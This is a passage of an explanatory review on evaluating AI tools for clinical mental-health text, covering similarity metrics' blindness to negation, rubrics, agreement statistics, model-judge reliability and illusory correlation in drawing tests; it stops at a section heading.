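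The tests used short phrases about length, mass, volume and time, not clinical notes. But clinical notes contain many quantities that a decision may depend on, such as whether a questionnaire score is 5 or 15, or whether symptoms have lasted two weeks or two years. An evaluator who relies on embeddings should test such pairs before assuming that the similarity score will reflect the difference.

Bouhsine's argument therefore supports using cosine similarity to rank texts, provided that the model's training suits that use. It does not give a score of 0.75 a fixed meaning or show that the ranking is clinically meaningful. Developers generally train embedding models to place related texts close together, and "the patient is suicidal" and "the patient is not suicidal" are closely related despite their opposite clinical meanings.

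### When one word reverses the note

A clinician's note might read, "The patient has slept badly for three weeks, has withdrawn from friends and denies suicidal intent." One tool copies it exactly, except that it changes "denies" to "reports". Another writes, "Three weeks of poor sleep. She avoids her friends and says she does not intend to end her life."

The copied note shares 15 of its 16 words with the original, so its single-word ROUGE score is 0.94. The paraphrase shares only "three", "weeks", "friends" and "and", so it scores 0.23. The paraphrase is accurate, but the copy could lead to an unnecessary emergency assessment.

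BERTScore would penalize the paraphrase less, but it would also penalize the single changed word too little. Suppose, with invented values, that each of the 15 unchanged words matches its counterpart at 0.98 and that "reports" matches "denies" at 0.70. The average is 0.96. In a 400-word report with the same values, the changed word would lower the average by less than 0.001. The penalty for a reversed statement therefore shrinks as the report gets longer, even though the error is just as dangerous to the patient.

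Tests of embeddings show the same weakness with negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between a long sentence about research grants and a version with two added words that barely alter its meaning. After negating one of the sentences, the cosine is 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a headline about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity with a paraphrase and with a negated version. Most of the models tested did not rate the paraphrase as much closer to the headline than the negated version.

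*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces embeddings' difficulty with negation to the way models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in similar surroundings. The paper reports a partial remedy in which further training on contrasting examples written by a language model significantly improved results on negation tests, while performance on general tests stayed about the same. A study that uses embeddings therefore needs to show that its model is one of those that handle negation better.

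### Tests on medical text

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) effectively tested a large version of the deliberately wrong report. They asked seven language models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The models worked from summaries of those studies. In one condition, the researchers first reversed the factual claims in all the summaries, and the models wrote fluent but false conclusions.

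A panel of three language models scored each conclusion against the published one on a scale from 0 to 5. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the average score fell from 3.16 with true summaries to 1.01 with reversed ones, while its BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845, which is within the margin of error. For five of the seven models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the reversed summaries. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since its scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of human annotators (pharmacists, biologists and people with biohealth degrees), and that check did not include the reversed condition. Still, a conclusion drawn from reversed evidence should score much worse on any measure of accuracy.

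The average BERTScores that Ha and colleagues report all lie between 0.83 and 0.855, for good and bad conclusions alike. False conclusions can score 0.84, which readers may mistake for a good mark because the scale appears to run from 0 to 1. Some researchers rescale BERTScore by subtracting a baseline, which spreads the values out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *RadEval* that studies also differ in the language model and layer they use to calculate it. BERTScores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rescaling, model and layer all match.

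Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, studied errors in radiology reports. They had a language model rewrite parts of real reports and clinicians check the results, producing 400 pairs. Some rewrites contained clinically significant errors, such as changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm. Others were harmless, such as calling a "mass" a "lesion". The average BERTScore was 97.3 out of 100 for the significant errors and 93.0 for the harmless rewrites. For changes involving negation, the averages were 97.7 and 88.9. The significant errors had a higher average score than the harmless rewrites on seven of the study's nine measures.

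The reversal is partly due to the study's design. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with dangerous errors and cut it down in the harmless pairs, so that measures could not score well on shared text alone. The reversal is good evidence that the amount of shared text can outweigh the importance of what changed, but given this design, it doesn't mean that BERTScore would usually give the worse of two real reports a higher score.

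Xu and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they used errors that AI systems actually made. Three systems each wrote one report for each of 208 X-ray studies, and radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in the 624 reports. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between BERTScore and the error counts. Tau should be negative, since better scores ought to go with fewer errors. Across all the reports, it was −0.03, indistinguishable from no relation. Among reports about the same X-ray study, it was −0.16, a weak but statistically reliable relation.

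A tau of −0.16 means that, leaving ties aside, BERTScore ranked the report with fewer errors higher in roughly 58 of 100 pairs. Shared content would explain why the two analyses differ. Reports about one study are compared with the same reference text, so that text contributes similarly to all their scores. Across studies, some reference texts are easier to match, for instance because they are short and use standard phrases, so a high score may reflect an easy reference text rather than a careful report.

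BERTScore was reliably related to the number of significant grammar and readability problems radiologists found (tau = −0.25), although that figure comes from only 35 studies. It showed no reliable relation to false findings or findings in the wrong place, even though it was among the three best measures for both.

Radiology reports are shorter and more standardised than psychological interpretations, and a radiologist can check them against the image. BERTScore probably won't track errors better in psychological interpretations than it does in radiology, because the errors are harder to define.

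### Symptoms under different embedding models

Psychiatric symptom descriptions overlap in wording even where clinicians treat the symptoms as distinct. *A multi-layer similarity approach for analyzing ADHD symptomology and assessment methods* (Shamsi, Hussain and Zaman, 2026) examines the 18 symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. It compares the symptoms within each of the manual's two groups, inattention and hyperactivity/impulsivity, using one embedding model trained on biomedical text and one general-purpose model.

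The biomedical and general models agreed only moderately on which symptoms were most alike, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for inattention and 0.63 for hyperactivity/impulsivity. To select unusually similar pairs, the researchers had to set a different threshold for each model (0.65 and 0.79 for inattention, 0.47 and 0.67 for hyperactivity/impulsivity). The selected pairs largely overlapped for inattention, but for hyperactivity/impulsivity the biomedical model yielded one pair and the general model three, with none in common.

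The researchers kept the biomedical model because they judged it better at telling clinically distinct symptoms apart, though they acknowledge that they had no clinical standard for judging which model was right. They then tested it on a general benchmark, where its similarities correlated at 0.96 with human ratings. But they describe the model as fine-tuned on sentence-similarity data, and its name refers to the same benchmark, so this figure probably overstates how well it would do on new text. Even a clear result would need interpretation, because symptoms with similar descriptions can reflect different problems. "Makes careless mistakes" and "fails to finish tasks" scored 0.63, among the highest similarities in the study, but the researchers argue that the first reflects lapses of attention and the second reflects problems with working memory.

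In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) compared expert and embedding-based groupings of questionnaire items for six conditions, including depression, mania and sleep disorders. For each condition, three clinical experts independently sorted the items by symptom, and a program grouped them by their all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings. The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

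Experts agreed with one another at 0.40 to 0.82, depending on the condition, while the embedding groups agreed with the experts' consensus at only 0.19 to 0.37. Experts agreed most on adult depression, at 0.82, but the embedding groups reached only 0.37 there. Anisotropy is an unlikely explanation, because all-mpnet-base's embeddings were among the best spread in Parupudi's test. It seems more likely that similarity of wording doesn't reliably show whether two items describe the same symptom. For example, "I sleep more than usual" and "I sleep less than usual" are worded almost identically, but a clinician may want to keep them apart.

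The comparison was somewhat unfair to the embeddings because the experts had a list of symptoms to choose from, whereas the program had only the number of groups. When Böke and colleagues gave an older language model, GPT-3.5, the list and asked it to assign each item, agreement with the experts rose to 0.69 for adult depression, but for sleep disorders it was 0.20, slightly below the embeddings. The embedding groups also agreed with the experts' groups well above chance for every condition. Embeddings therefore carry information about symptoms, but a score built on them cannot replace an expert's judgement that two statements describe the same symptom.

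### Where these measures are useful

Ranking versions of a tool is still the most defensible use of these scores. Developers should keep the cases, reference texts, embedding model and settings the same, so that most of what makes raw values hard to interpret affects every version alike. Even then, the scores may be only weakly related to quality, as in the radiology data, so developers need many cases and should have clinicians judge small differences. Developers should also check whether the top-scoring version is longer or vaguer than the others, since length and vagueness can both raise a score.

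Similarity can also help developers choose which outputs to read. After an update, a developer can compare the new reports with the old ones and read those that changed most. This will catch a tool that has started writing about something else, but it will miss a single word changed to its opposite. A developer can also quickly test for generic text by comparing a tool's reports about different patients with one another. If they are much more alike than an expert's reports about the same patients, the tool is probably writing nearly the same thing about everyone.

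Similarity scores are also suitable for tools meant to imitate a house style, as in the suicide-prevention work, and for searching an archive for notes on related problems, where a clinician will read the results.

The evidence does not support a rule such as "deploy the tool if its average similarity exceeds 0.75". Statements that a patient's safety depends on, such as whether someone reports or denies suicidal intent, each need a separate check, because an error in one can have little effect on the similarity score when several hundred correct words surround it.

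## The case for rubrics, clinical ratings and model judges

Evaluators can compare specific judgements instead of scoring whole texts. For example, they can check whether the tool recorded that the patient has withdrawn from friends, and whether it rated the sleep problems as mild or severe. The expert is still the standard, but evaluators can see which judgements the tool got wrong. They can also give more weight to an error about suicidal intent than to a missing detail about the patient's job.

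Two experts can answer the same questions independently, which shows how much agreement anyone could reasonably expect from a tool. (Whether the experts are right about the patient is a separate matter.)

### Three ways to compare judgements

A rubric is a list of items that an evaluator looks for in an output. Clinicians first agree on what a good output should contain. For a note on a first interview, that might be the reason for coming, the current symptoms, any suicidal thoughts and the plan. An evaluator then marks each item as present or absent, and may also check every sentence of the note against the interview. The score is the share of items covered or sentences supported.

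With a clinical scale, the tool and a clinician independently fill in the same established form about the same patient. The Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), for instance, has ten items, such as reported sadness and loss of appetite, each scored from 0 to 6. Each item then has two scores to compare, so differences in wording and style no longer affect the comparison.

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Researchers give it the output and instructions, often with a transcript, reference text or rubric, and it returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. The judge stands in for an expert, so researchers have to show that its scores match those an expert would give.

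### Measuring agreement and error

Suppose a clinician scores six patients 4, 8, 13, 14, 20 and 25 on a depression scale from 0 to 30, where 15 or more leads to treatment. Tool A rates everyone three points too high, at 7, 11, 16, 17, 23 and 28. Tool B rates half the patients three points too high and the rest three points too low, at 7, 5, 16, 11, 23 and 22.

| Statistic | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
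| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Mean absolute error | 3 | 3 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa for "15 or more" | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mean difference from the clinician | +3 | 0 |
| Bland-Altman limits | 3 to 3 | −6.4 to 6.4 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding three points to every score doesn't change the correlation, so Tool A correlates perfectly with the clinician even though it would send the third and fourth patients for treatment and the clinician would not.

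Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. It is easy to interpret because it is in points on the scale, but it doesn't distinguish the two tools, since it is 3 for both.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients:

ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + rater variance + residual variance)

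For Tool A, the patient variance is 58.8, the constant three-point gap between tool and clinician adds a rater variance of 4.5, and the residual variance is zero. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 58.8/63.3, or 0.93. Another version of the ICC ignores constant gaps and would give Tool A a 1. The ICC also depends heavily on how much the patients vary. If their variance were 9, the same three-point error would give 9/13.5, or 0.67. A tool with a high ICC in a study that mixed healthy and severely ill people may therefore have a lower one in a clinic where nearly everyone is moderately depressed.

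Cohen's kappa applies to categories, and corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The clinician puts two of the six patients at 15 or above and Tool A puts four there. They agree on four of the six, or 0.67. Chance agreement is (2/6 × 4/6) + (4/6 × 2/6), or 0.44, so kappa is 0.22/0.56, or 0.40. Weighted kappa, used for ordered categories, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. For both kappa and alpha, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

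The Bland-Altman method calculates the difference between the tool's score and the clinician's for each patient. The mean difference is the bias, and the limits of agreement lie 1.96 standard deviations on either side of it. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within the limits. This method shows how the two tools differ. Subtracting three points from every score would correct Tool A completely, but adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not help Tool B.

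Language models sometimes behave like Tool A. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) compared how three models and expert suicidologists rated the appropriateness of 48 replies to suicidal people. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correlated at 0.93 with the experts but scored 40 of the 48 replies higher than they did. Its average score was 0.67, on the "appropriate" side of the scale, while the experts' average was −0.20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at 0.96 and scored 39 replies higher than the experts did. The correlations alone do not show that both models were too lenient about replies to people at risk.

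### Therapy notes with and without a rubric

The best evidence that specific questions work better than general impressions comes from *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of therapy session notes. The researchers drafted a rubric with an experienced therapist over three one-hour sessions, and four more therapists checked it. The rubric covers the four sections of a common note format: what the client reports, what the therapist observes, the assessment and the plan. Its items include the client's main complaint, mental state, diagnosis or symptoms, and future interventions.

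The researchers took 50 conversations from a public collection of counselling dialogues and obtained three notes for each, one by a therapist and one each by two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large V2. Nine therapists who had not written any of the notes evaluated them, with two evaluating each note. They marked which rubric items the note covered and which sentences did not address any item. They also compared each sentence with the transcript and recorded whether it was supported, was a misreading of what the client had said, or had no basis in the transcript. Separately, they rated each note from 1 to 5 for completeness, conciseness, faithfulness and overall acceptability.

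The two evaluators, both licensed therapists, agreed more when they used the rubric procedure than when they gave notes general ratings out of five. Their general ratings for completeness agreed barely more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha for completeness was 0.52 with the rubric and 0.08 with general ratings, compared with 0.49 and 0.16 for conciseness and 0.62 and 0.18 for faithfulness.

The two procedures also gave opposite answers about faithfulness:

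| Measure | Therapists' notes | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric items covered | 29.5% | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| Sentences that serve a rubric item | 75.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Faithfulness, checked by sentence | 87.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Faithfulness, general rating (1–5) | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.90 |
| Acceptability, general rating (1–5) | 2.34 | 3.34 | 3.73 |

When the evaluators checked sentences from the notes against the transcript, they found problems in about three in ten of the models' sentences and about one in eight of the therapists'. Yet when asked for a general impression, the same evaluators rated the models' notes as more faithful. Shah and colleagues suspect that they mistook fluent writing for accuracy. The models' plan sections, which cover future treatment, were also much longer, averaging 78.5 words against the therapists' 29.

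The paper is inconsistent about whether the evaluators knew which notes came from a model. The researchers describe a blind test in one place but write in another that they revealed the sources. If the evaluators did know, their expectations may have affected the general ratings more than the sentence checks, because whether a sentence is in the transcript is a factual question.

The rubric's alpha of 0.62 is far better than 0.18, but still low for decisions about individual notes. Part of the gap may be statistical, because most general ratings of faithfulness and conciseness were close to 5, and alpha tends to be low when nearly every score is the same. That can't explain the result for completeness, where the ratings varied a good deal and alpha was lowest.

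The completeness score can also reward made-up details. Some rubric items, such as homework from earlier sessions or questionnaire results, may never have come up in the conversation, but a note in which the model invents them scores higher than one that correctly leaves them out. A developer who used only this score could end up choosing the model that invents the most, so the sentence check is essential, although it is also the most expensive part of the procedure.

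### Agreement on clinical scales

Notes are summaries, and a rubric for them mostly shows whether the writer recorded what happened. Rating on a clinical scale is closer to assessment, because the rater has to judge how severe a problem is.

In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a small German language model to score nine of the ten MADRS items from interviews. They left out apparent sadness, which a clinician judges partly from the patient's face and posture. The model's mean absolute error was 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the item, compared with an average of 1.7 for a method that gave everyone the mean score. Between 79% and 88% of the model's scores were within one point of the clinician's, but only 35% to 49% matched exactly.

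A margin of one point either way is generous on a scale from 0 to 6. A program that answered 3 every time would be "correct" for every patient scoring 2, 3 or 4. Mean absolute error also leaves out the direction of the errors. An average error of 0.83 on each of nine items adds up to about 7.5 points if the errors all go in the same direction, and to much less if they cancel out. The researchers also didn't keep all the clinicians' separate scores, so the study can't show how much two clinicians would have differed.

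Sixty-one of the 126 interviews were synthetic. Weber and colleagues added them because some scores were rare among the 65 real ones. This gives the model enough training examples, but symptoms may be described more plainly in an interview written to illustrate a score of 5 than they would be by a patient, so results from real interviews alone are a better guide to clinical use.

*Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with three psychiatrists, who rated the severity of depression in 77 clinical notes from 1 to 7. Weighted kappas between pairs of psychiatrists were 0.77 to 0.78, and GPT-4o reached 0.85 against the average of the three.

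An average of three psychiatrists' ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. GPT-4o's agreement with that average therefore doesn't make it better than a psychiatrist. Its kappas with individual psychiatrists ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and the prompt, about the same as the psychiatrists' agreement with one another.

GPT-4o rated 22 notes too high and 9 too low, even though the researchers had rounded the psychiatrists' average up. All but one of these errors were by a single point. Overestimates were common when a note mentioned anxiety or came from a hospital ward. Agreement was much lower for short notes (0.72) than for long ones (0.92), so a clinic with brief notes should expect lower agreement than the headline figure.

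GPT-4o and the psychiatrists all read what another psychiatrist had written. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, gave models the harder task of working from what patients said. Psychiatrists interviewed 101 people with cancer and rated 39 items from 0 to 3 as they went. Three models then rated the same items from the Korean transcripts. The ICC with the psychiatrists was 0.872 for GPT-4o, 0.838 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.816 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When another psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the interviews, the ICC with the original ratings was 0.911.

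These ICCs pool 3,931 ratings of very different items. A model gets a higher ICC just by scoring symptoms that are common in cancer patients above rare ones, whoever the patient is. The results for clinically significant problems (scores of 2 or 3) are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 88% of the problems that the psychiatrists had found, but they had scored about a quarter of the problems it flagged below 2.

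Most of each model's errors on this threshold were overestimates (57% for GPT-4o, 63% for Gemini and 70% for Claude). A psychiatrist then reviewed every mismatch and judged that between 29% and 39% of them, depending on the model, could not be settled from the transcript. Among the clear errors, the most common cause was a misapplied severity threshold. When Claude and Gemini missed a problem, it was usually because the patient had only hinted at it. A developer could use these findings, which the ICC does not show, to improve the instructions.

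A total score can also hide such errors. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (2026), GPT-4o scored ten simulated patients on the Hamilton depression scale and reached an ICC of 0.974 for total scores, close to the experts' 0.992. But the experts agreed perfectly on 11 items and GPT-4o on only 2, and it tended to overestimate insomnia. Anyone who wanted to know whether a patient's sleep had improved would need the item scores.

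### When the tool misses the severe cases

Overestimating distress wastes time and causes worry, but underestimating suicide risk can lead to a death. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) found that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in 2023, often underestimated this risk. They took 100 transcripts from a German crisis text line for young people, 25 at each of four levels of risk. Four trained raters and the model scored 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness and previous attempts.

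The model identified 6% of the cases at very high risk when given a plain question and no examples, and 31% when the prompt included examples. Newer models may do much better, so these percentages shouldn't be used to judge current AI, but the study is still useful for learning how to read agreement statistics.

At its most predictable setting, the model with the plain question gave the same verdict about very high risk every time, for a reliability of 1.00, but it missed almost all the cases at very high risk (sensitivity 0.06). Its published agreement with the human raters on very high risk was also high, at 0.75, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha that corrects for agreement within each group of raters. From the model's sensitivity, its specificity of 1.00 and the 25% of cases at very high risk, we calculate an ordinary Cohen's kappa of only about 0.09.

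Another reason to distrust the alphas in this study is that the four human raters had an alpha of −0.02 for total scores, or no agreement beyond chance, although they agreed well on the risk levels based on those totals. The sensitivity figures are simpler and are a better guide to what would happen to callers.

The model's performance also varied greatly by item. It agreed almost perfectly with the raters on whether a young person heard voices, and poorly on hopelessness, where the raters themselves agreed less. Its result on social withdrawal is more troubling. The human raters agreed very well on that item (alpha of 0.92), so ambiguity can't explain why the model did little better than chance.

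Errors can also go in both directions within one study. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, six clinicians and sixteen models read transcripts of people telling their life stories in Polish, named a diagnosis without a list of options and rated its severity. Three of the seven people had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one had neither. Two Gemini Pro models from 2025 averaged 65% on diagnosis and severity combined, compared with 44% for the clinicians.

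The comparison favours the models because it sets the best of sixteen against the average of six clinicians. On diagnosis alone, twelve of the models scored 57% and the clinicians 51%. With only seven cases, neither difference is reliable, but the pattern of errors is clearer. The models recognised borderline disorder 98% of the time but also diagnosed it in people who did not have it, which the clinicians never did. The models recognised narcissistic disorder less than 4% of the time, against 33% for the clinicians. They also gave 16% of their diagnoses as avoidant personality disorder, which nobody in the study had. A single accuracy figure would conceal how rarely most of these models recognised narcissistic disorder.

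Newer models do not all lean towards finding illness. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched an expert panel on 72% of items, a higher score than 64% of the 108 early-career clinicians. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that the panel had not found, while the models more often marked an item as impossible to assess. That is sensible for items that depend on seeing the patient, since the models had only transcripts and the clinicians had video. But the models also did this for 19% of the items that could be assessed from the transcript alone, compared with 11% for the clinicians. Developers therefore have to measure the direction of error for their own tool and patients rather than assume it from earlier studies.

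### How well model judges track experts

In *TN-Eval*, each evaluation of a note cost $190. Evaluating 150 notes twice comes to $57,000, and a developer who changes the prompt has to pay again. Model judges are attractive because they cost a tiny fraction of that.

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) used a model judge for a test of 5,188 questions from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks. For open-ended questions, Llama 3.3 70B compared the tested model's answer with the textbook's and scored from 0 to 100 how well their clinical content matched, with instructions to ignore style and phrasing. This should handle a reversed diagnosis better than cosine similarity does, since the judge can compare the claims in the two answers.

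This is still a similarity score and shares some of the others' problems. MedGemma, a medical model, averaged 81.7 on management plans. That could mean every plan lacked some minor detail, or most were excellent and a few were dangerous. Fouda and colleagues chose Llama over two other candidate judges because it ranked outputs more consistently and separated good answers from poor ones more clearly. Those are useful qualities, but a judge with both could still apply different criteria from a psychiatrist. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own answers.

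Shah and colleagues compared three model judges with therapists, giving each model the rubric and asking about one item or sentence at a time. The judges' scores correlated with the therapists' rubric scores at 0.44 to 0.58 for completeness and 0.36 to 0.40 for conciseness. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the therapists' scores.

Specific questions did not always help the model judges as much as they helped the therapists. When judging conciseness, all three models did better with the rubric than with a general rating from 1 to 5. When judging completeness, Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the rubric, but Llama and Mistral did better with the general rating, at 0.55 each.

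The judges failed on faithfulness. Their general ratings correlated at −0.15 to −0.22 with the therapists' sentence checks, so notes with more unsupported sentences tended to get slightly higher marks. A separate program that compares statements with a source text had a correlation of 0.34. These judges date from 2024, and current models are much better at checking a text against a source. But the researchers could detect the failure only because therapists had done the same task.

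Kim and colleagues used newer judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score the explanations that models gave for their symptom ratings. They hid which model had written each explanation and averaged the three judges' scores. In a check on ten patients, the ICC with psychiatrists ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the quality scored. This agreement is moderate to good, and similar to how well the judges in *MedMeta* followed human annotators.

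In the same study, explanations with a clearer structure tended to accompany larger errors in the ratings, as did explanations with more specific evidence for two of the three models. This may be because difficult cases drew longer arguments from the models. Even so, a judge that gave high marks for well-organised, well-documented reasoning would have favoured some of the worst ratings.

### Near-perfect scores and shared bias

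In *CARE-MH*, a study of supportive replies rather than assessments, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) reran three existing tests with different judges. On a ten-point scale for overall quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own replies an average of 9.99, GPT-4.1's 9.29 and human-written ones 4.92. It also gave its own replies 10.00 for relevance, respect and factual consistency. A better model could not score higher, so the test can no longer measure improvement. Llama 3.3 was a less generous judge, but it barely distinguished between four other models, whose averages ranged from 8.92 to 8.98.

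Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also ranked Gemini's replies first for empathy and the human ones last, so Gemini may favour its own replies, but that can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 scored its own replies at 8.53 and Gemini's at 8.99. Perhaps Gemini's replies really were the best. It is also possible that all these judges score long, warm and well-organised replies more highly because they were trained on similar text and similar human feedback. In that case, the agreement of all eight judges is much weaker evidence than it seems.

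Shared bias is worse in assessment, because the judge may repeat the tool's mistake. Suppose a tool is wrong about 20 patients in 100, and a judge misses 20% of errors. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the tool's, it will approve 4 of the 20 wrong assessments. Now suppose both models classify tiredness in cancer patients as depression, and this accounts for 10 of the 20 errors. The judge will approve all 10 of those and, at the same 20% miss rate, 2 of the other 10. That makes 12 wrong assessments approved, three times as many as before. Using a judge from another company helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

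Scores also change with the judge. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced discontinued judges with newer versions from the same companies, scores for identical replies fell on nearly every measure, with the largest drops in empathy and active listening. Rankings were much more stable. As with cosine similarity, a model judge is safer for comparing versions of a tool than for deciding whether one passes, and the same judge must score every version.

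### What a checked judge can do

Defenders of model judges can reply that a biased judge can still be useful if researchers know how it errs. Human raters have biases too, and the therapists in *TN-Eval* misjudged faithfulness when they gave general ratings. If clinicians score a sample of the same outputs, researchers can measure the judge's errors and allow for them.

Suppose a model judge checks 1,000 notes for whether they correctly report suicidal thoughts, and passes 900. Clinicians read all 100 that failed and find that 30 are correct. They also read a random 100 of those that passed and find 5 wrong. They can then estimate that 95% of the 900 passed notes are correct, which is 855, and add the 30 to get 885 correct notes in total. The clinicians read 200 notes instead of 1,000, and the developer doesn't have to trust the judge to trust the estimate.

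By the same numbers, the judge caught 70 wrong notes but missed an estimated 45 others, so it found only about 61% of the errors. That may be good enough for choosing between two prompts, but not for serving as the only protection for patients whose notes are wrong about suicide.

The reply is convincing only if the model judge is checked on the task it will be used for. A judge that agrees with pharmacists about research summaries, or with therapists about whether a note is concise, may do badly at rating suicide risk from a teenager's messages. Clinicians need to score the same kind of output that the judge will rate, in the same language, and the sample needs enough severe cases to show whether the judge misses them. Two clinicians should score each output independently, so that researchers can compare the judge's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. Researchers need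 to repeat the check if the judge, the tool or the instructions change, because any of these changes can alter the judge's errors.

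## Whether agreement among experts shows that a judgement is correct

Evaluators who use similarity scores, rubrics or checks of model judges assume that the expert is right about the patient, and when several experts agree, they tend to treat the shared answer as the truth. Drawing tests show that experts can agree without good evidence that they are right. Psychologists have agreed for decades on what certain features of a drawing indicate about the person who drew it, but studies of those people have mostly failed to find the connection.

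### Unusual eyes and suspicious people

In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, a clinician asks someone to draw a person and infers personality traits and symptoms from the drawing. By the 1960s many studies had failed to support these inferences, yet clinicians kept using the test. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a set of experiments, published in 1967, in which the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman tried to find out why.

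The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which traits and symptoms. Of those who answered, 91% reported that atypical eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. The psychologists largely agreed on these links, but earlier research had already contradicted them.

The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so suspicious men were no more likely than others to have drawn unusual eyes. The students still reported that unusual eyes went with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worries about manliness, the same links that clinicians believed they had learned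 from patients.

*Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports that students in the original experiment saw each drawing for 30 seconds. When the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the same drawings on three consecutive days, and again with unlimited viewing time, the effect was just as strong.

They named the effect illusory correlation, which means seeing a link between two things that are unrelated, more weakly related than they seem, or related in the opposite direction. They attributed it to people associating eyes with suspicion before they look at any drawing. Chapman and Chapman (1982) later suggested in *Test results are what you think they are* that such tests may be projective in another sense, because clinicians project their own assumptions into the results.

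An invented set of 100 patients shows why years of practice may not correct the mistake:

| | Unusual eyes | Ordinary eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10 | 10 |
| Not suspicious | 40 | 40 |

Half of the suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, and so did half of the others, so unusual eyes don't help to identify suspicious patients. But a clinician will remember the ten suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, because they fit the theory. Watts and colleagues explain that people give too much weight to cases where both features are present and have trouble keeping track of things that did not happen. A clinician with twenty years of practice has more of these memories than a beginner, and may well be more confident.

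Training can even make people see more links that don't exist. In a 1976 experiment that Watts and colleagues describe, two groups studied statements about behaviour paired with scales from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The researchers had arranged the pairs so that no statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Undergraduates saw a false link for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine.

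### How a text-trained model could match the experts

Suppose an expert and a tool both judge every patient in the table who drew unusual eyes to be suspicious. They agree on all 100 patients, so Cohen's kappa is 1. But both identify only 10 of the 20 suspicious patients and clear only 40 of the 80 others, which is no better than the expected result of tossing a coin.

A language model could pick up this rule without any data about patients, because handbooks for drawing tests state it and everyday language links the same ideas. King and Koehler measured how much such links between words can influence people's judgements, using graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting. They collected 40 handwritten copies of the same recipe and paired them at random with invented personality profiles. Seventy-eight students studied the pairs for 15 minutes and then judged which features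 of handwriting went with which traits. A separate group of 80 students, who were told nothing about handwriting, rated how similar in meaning pairs of words were, such as "fast" and "impulsive".

The word ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the first group's average judgements, although the handwriting and the profiles were unrelated. Half of the first group had worked from a casebook in which every personality score was reversed. Their judgements still correlated at 0.83 with those of the other half, although reversing the scores should, if anything, have made the judgements opposite.

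Language models learn from text which words go together, so a model could make the same judgements as these students. It could describe large eyes as a sign of mistrust and closely match the expert's interpretation, even if that description reflected nothing about the person who drew them. King and Koehler studied people, so this is an inference about models. A researcher could test it by giving a model the randomly paired cases and asking which features go with which traits. Until someone does this for drawings, the similarity that Wen and colleagues measured could come from real psychological insight, shared word associations or both.

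Professional graphologists agree with one another to some extent. King and Koehler cite a review of over 200 studies in which graphologists' interpretations of handwriting correlated with one another at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for people with no training. In the same review, the correlation between such interpretations and the writers' actual personality was 0.12 when everyone had copied the same text, and King and Koehler consider even that figure generous.

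### What studies of drawing tests found

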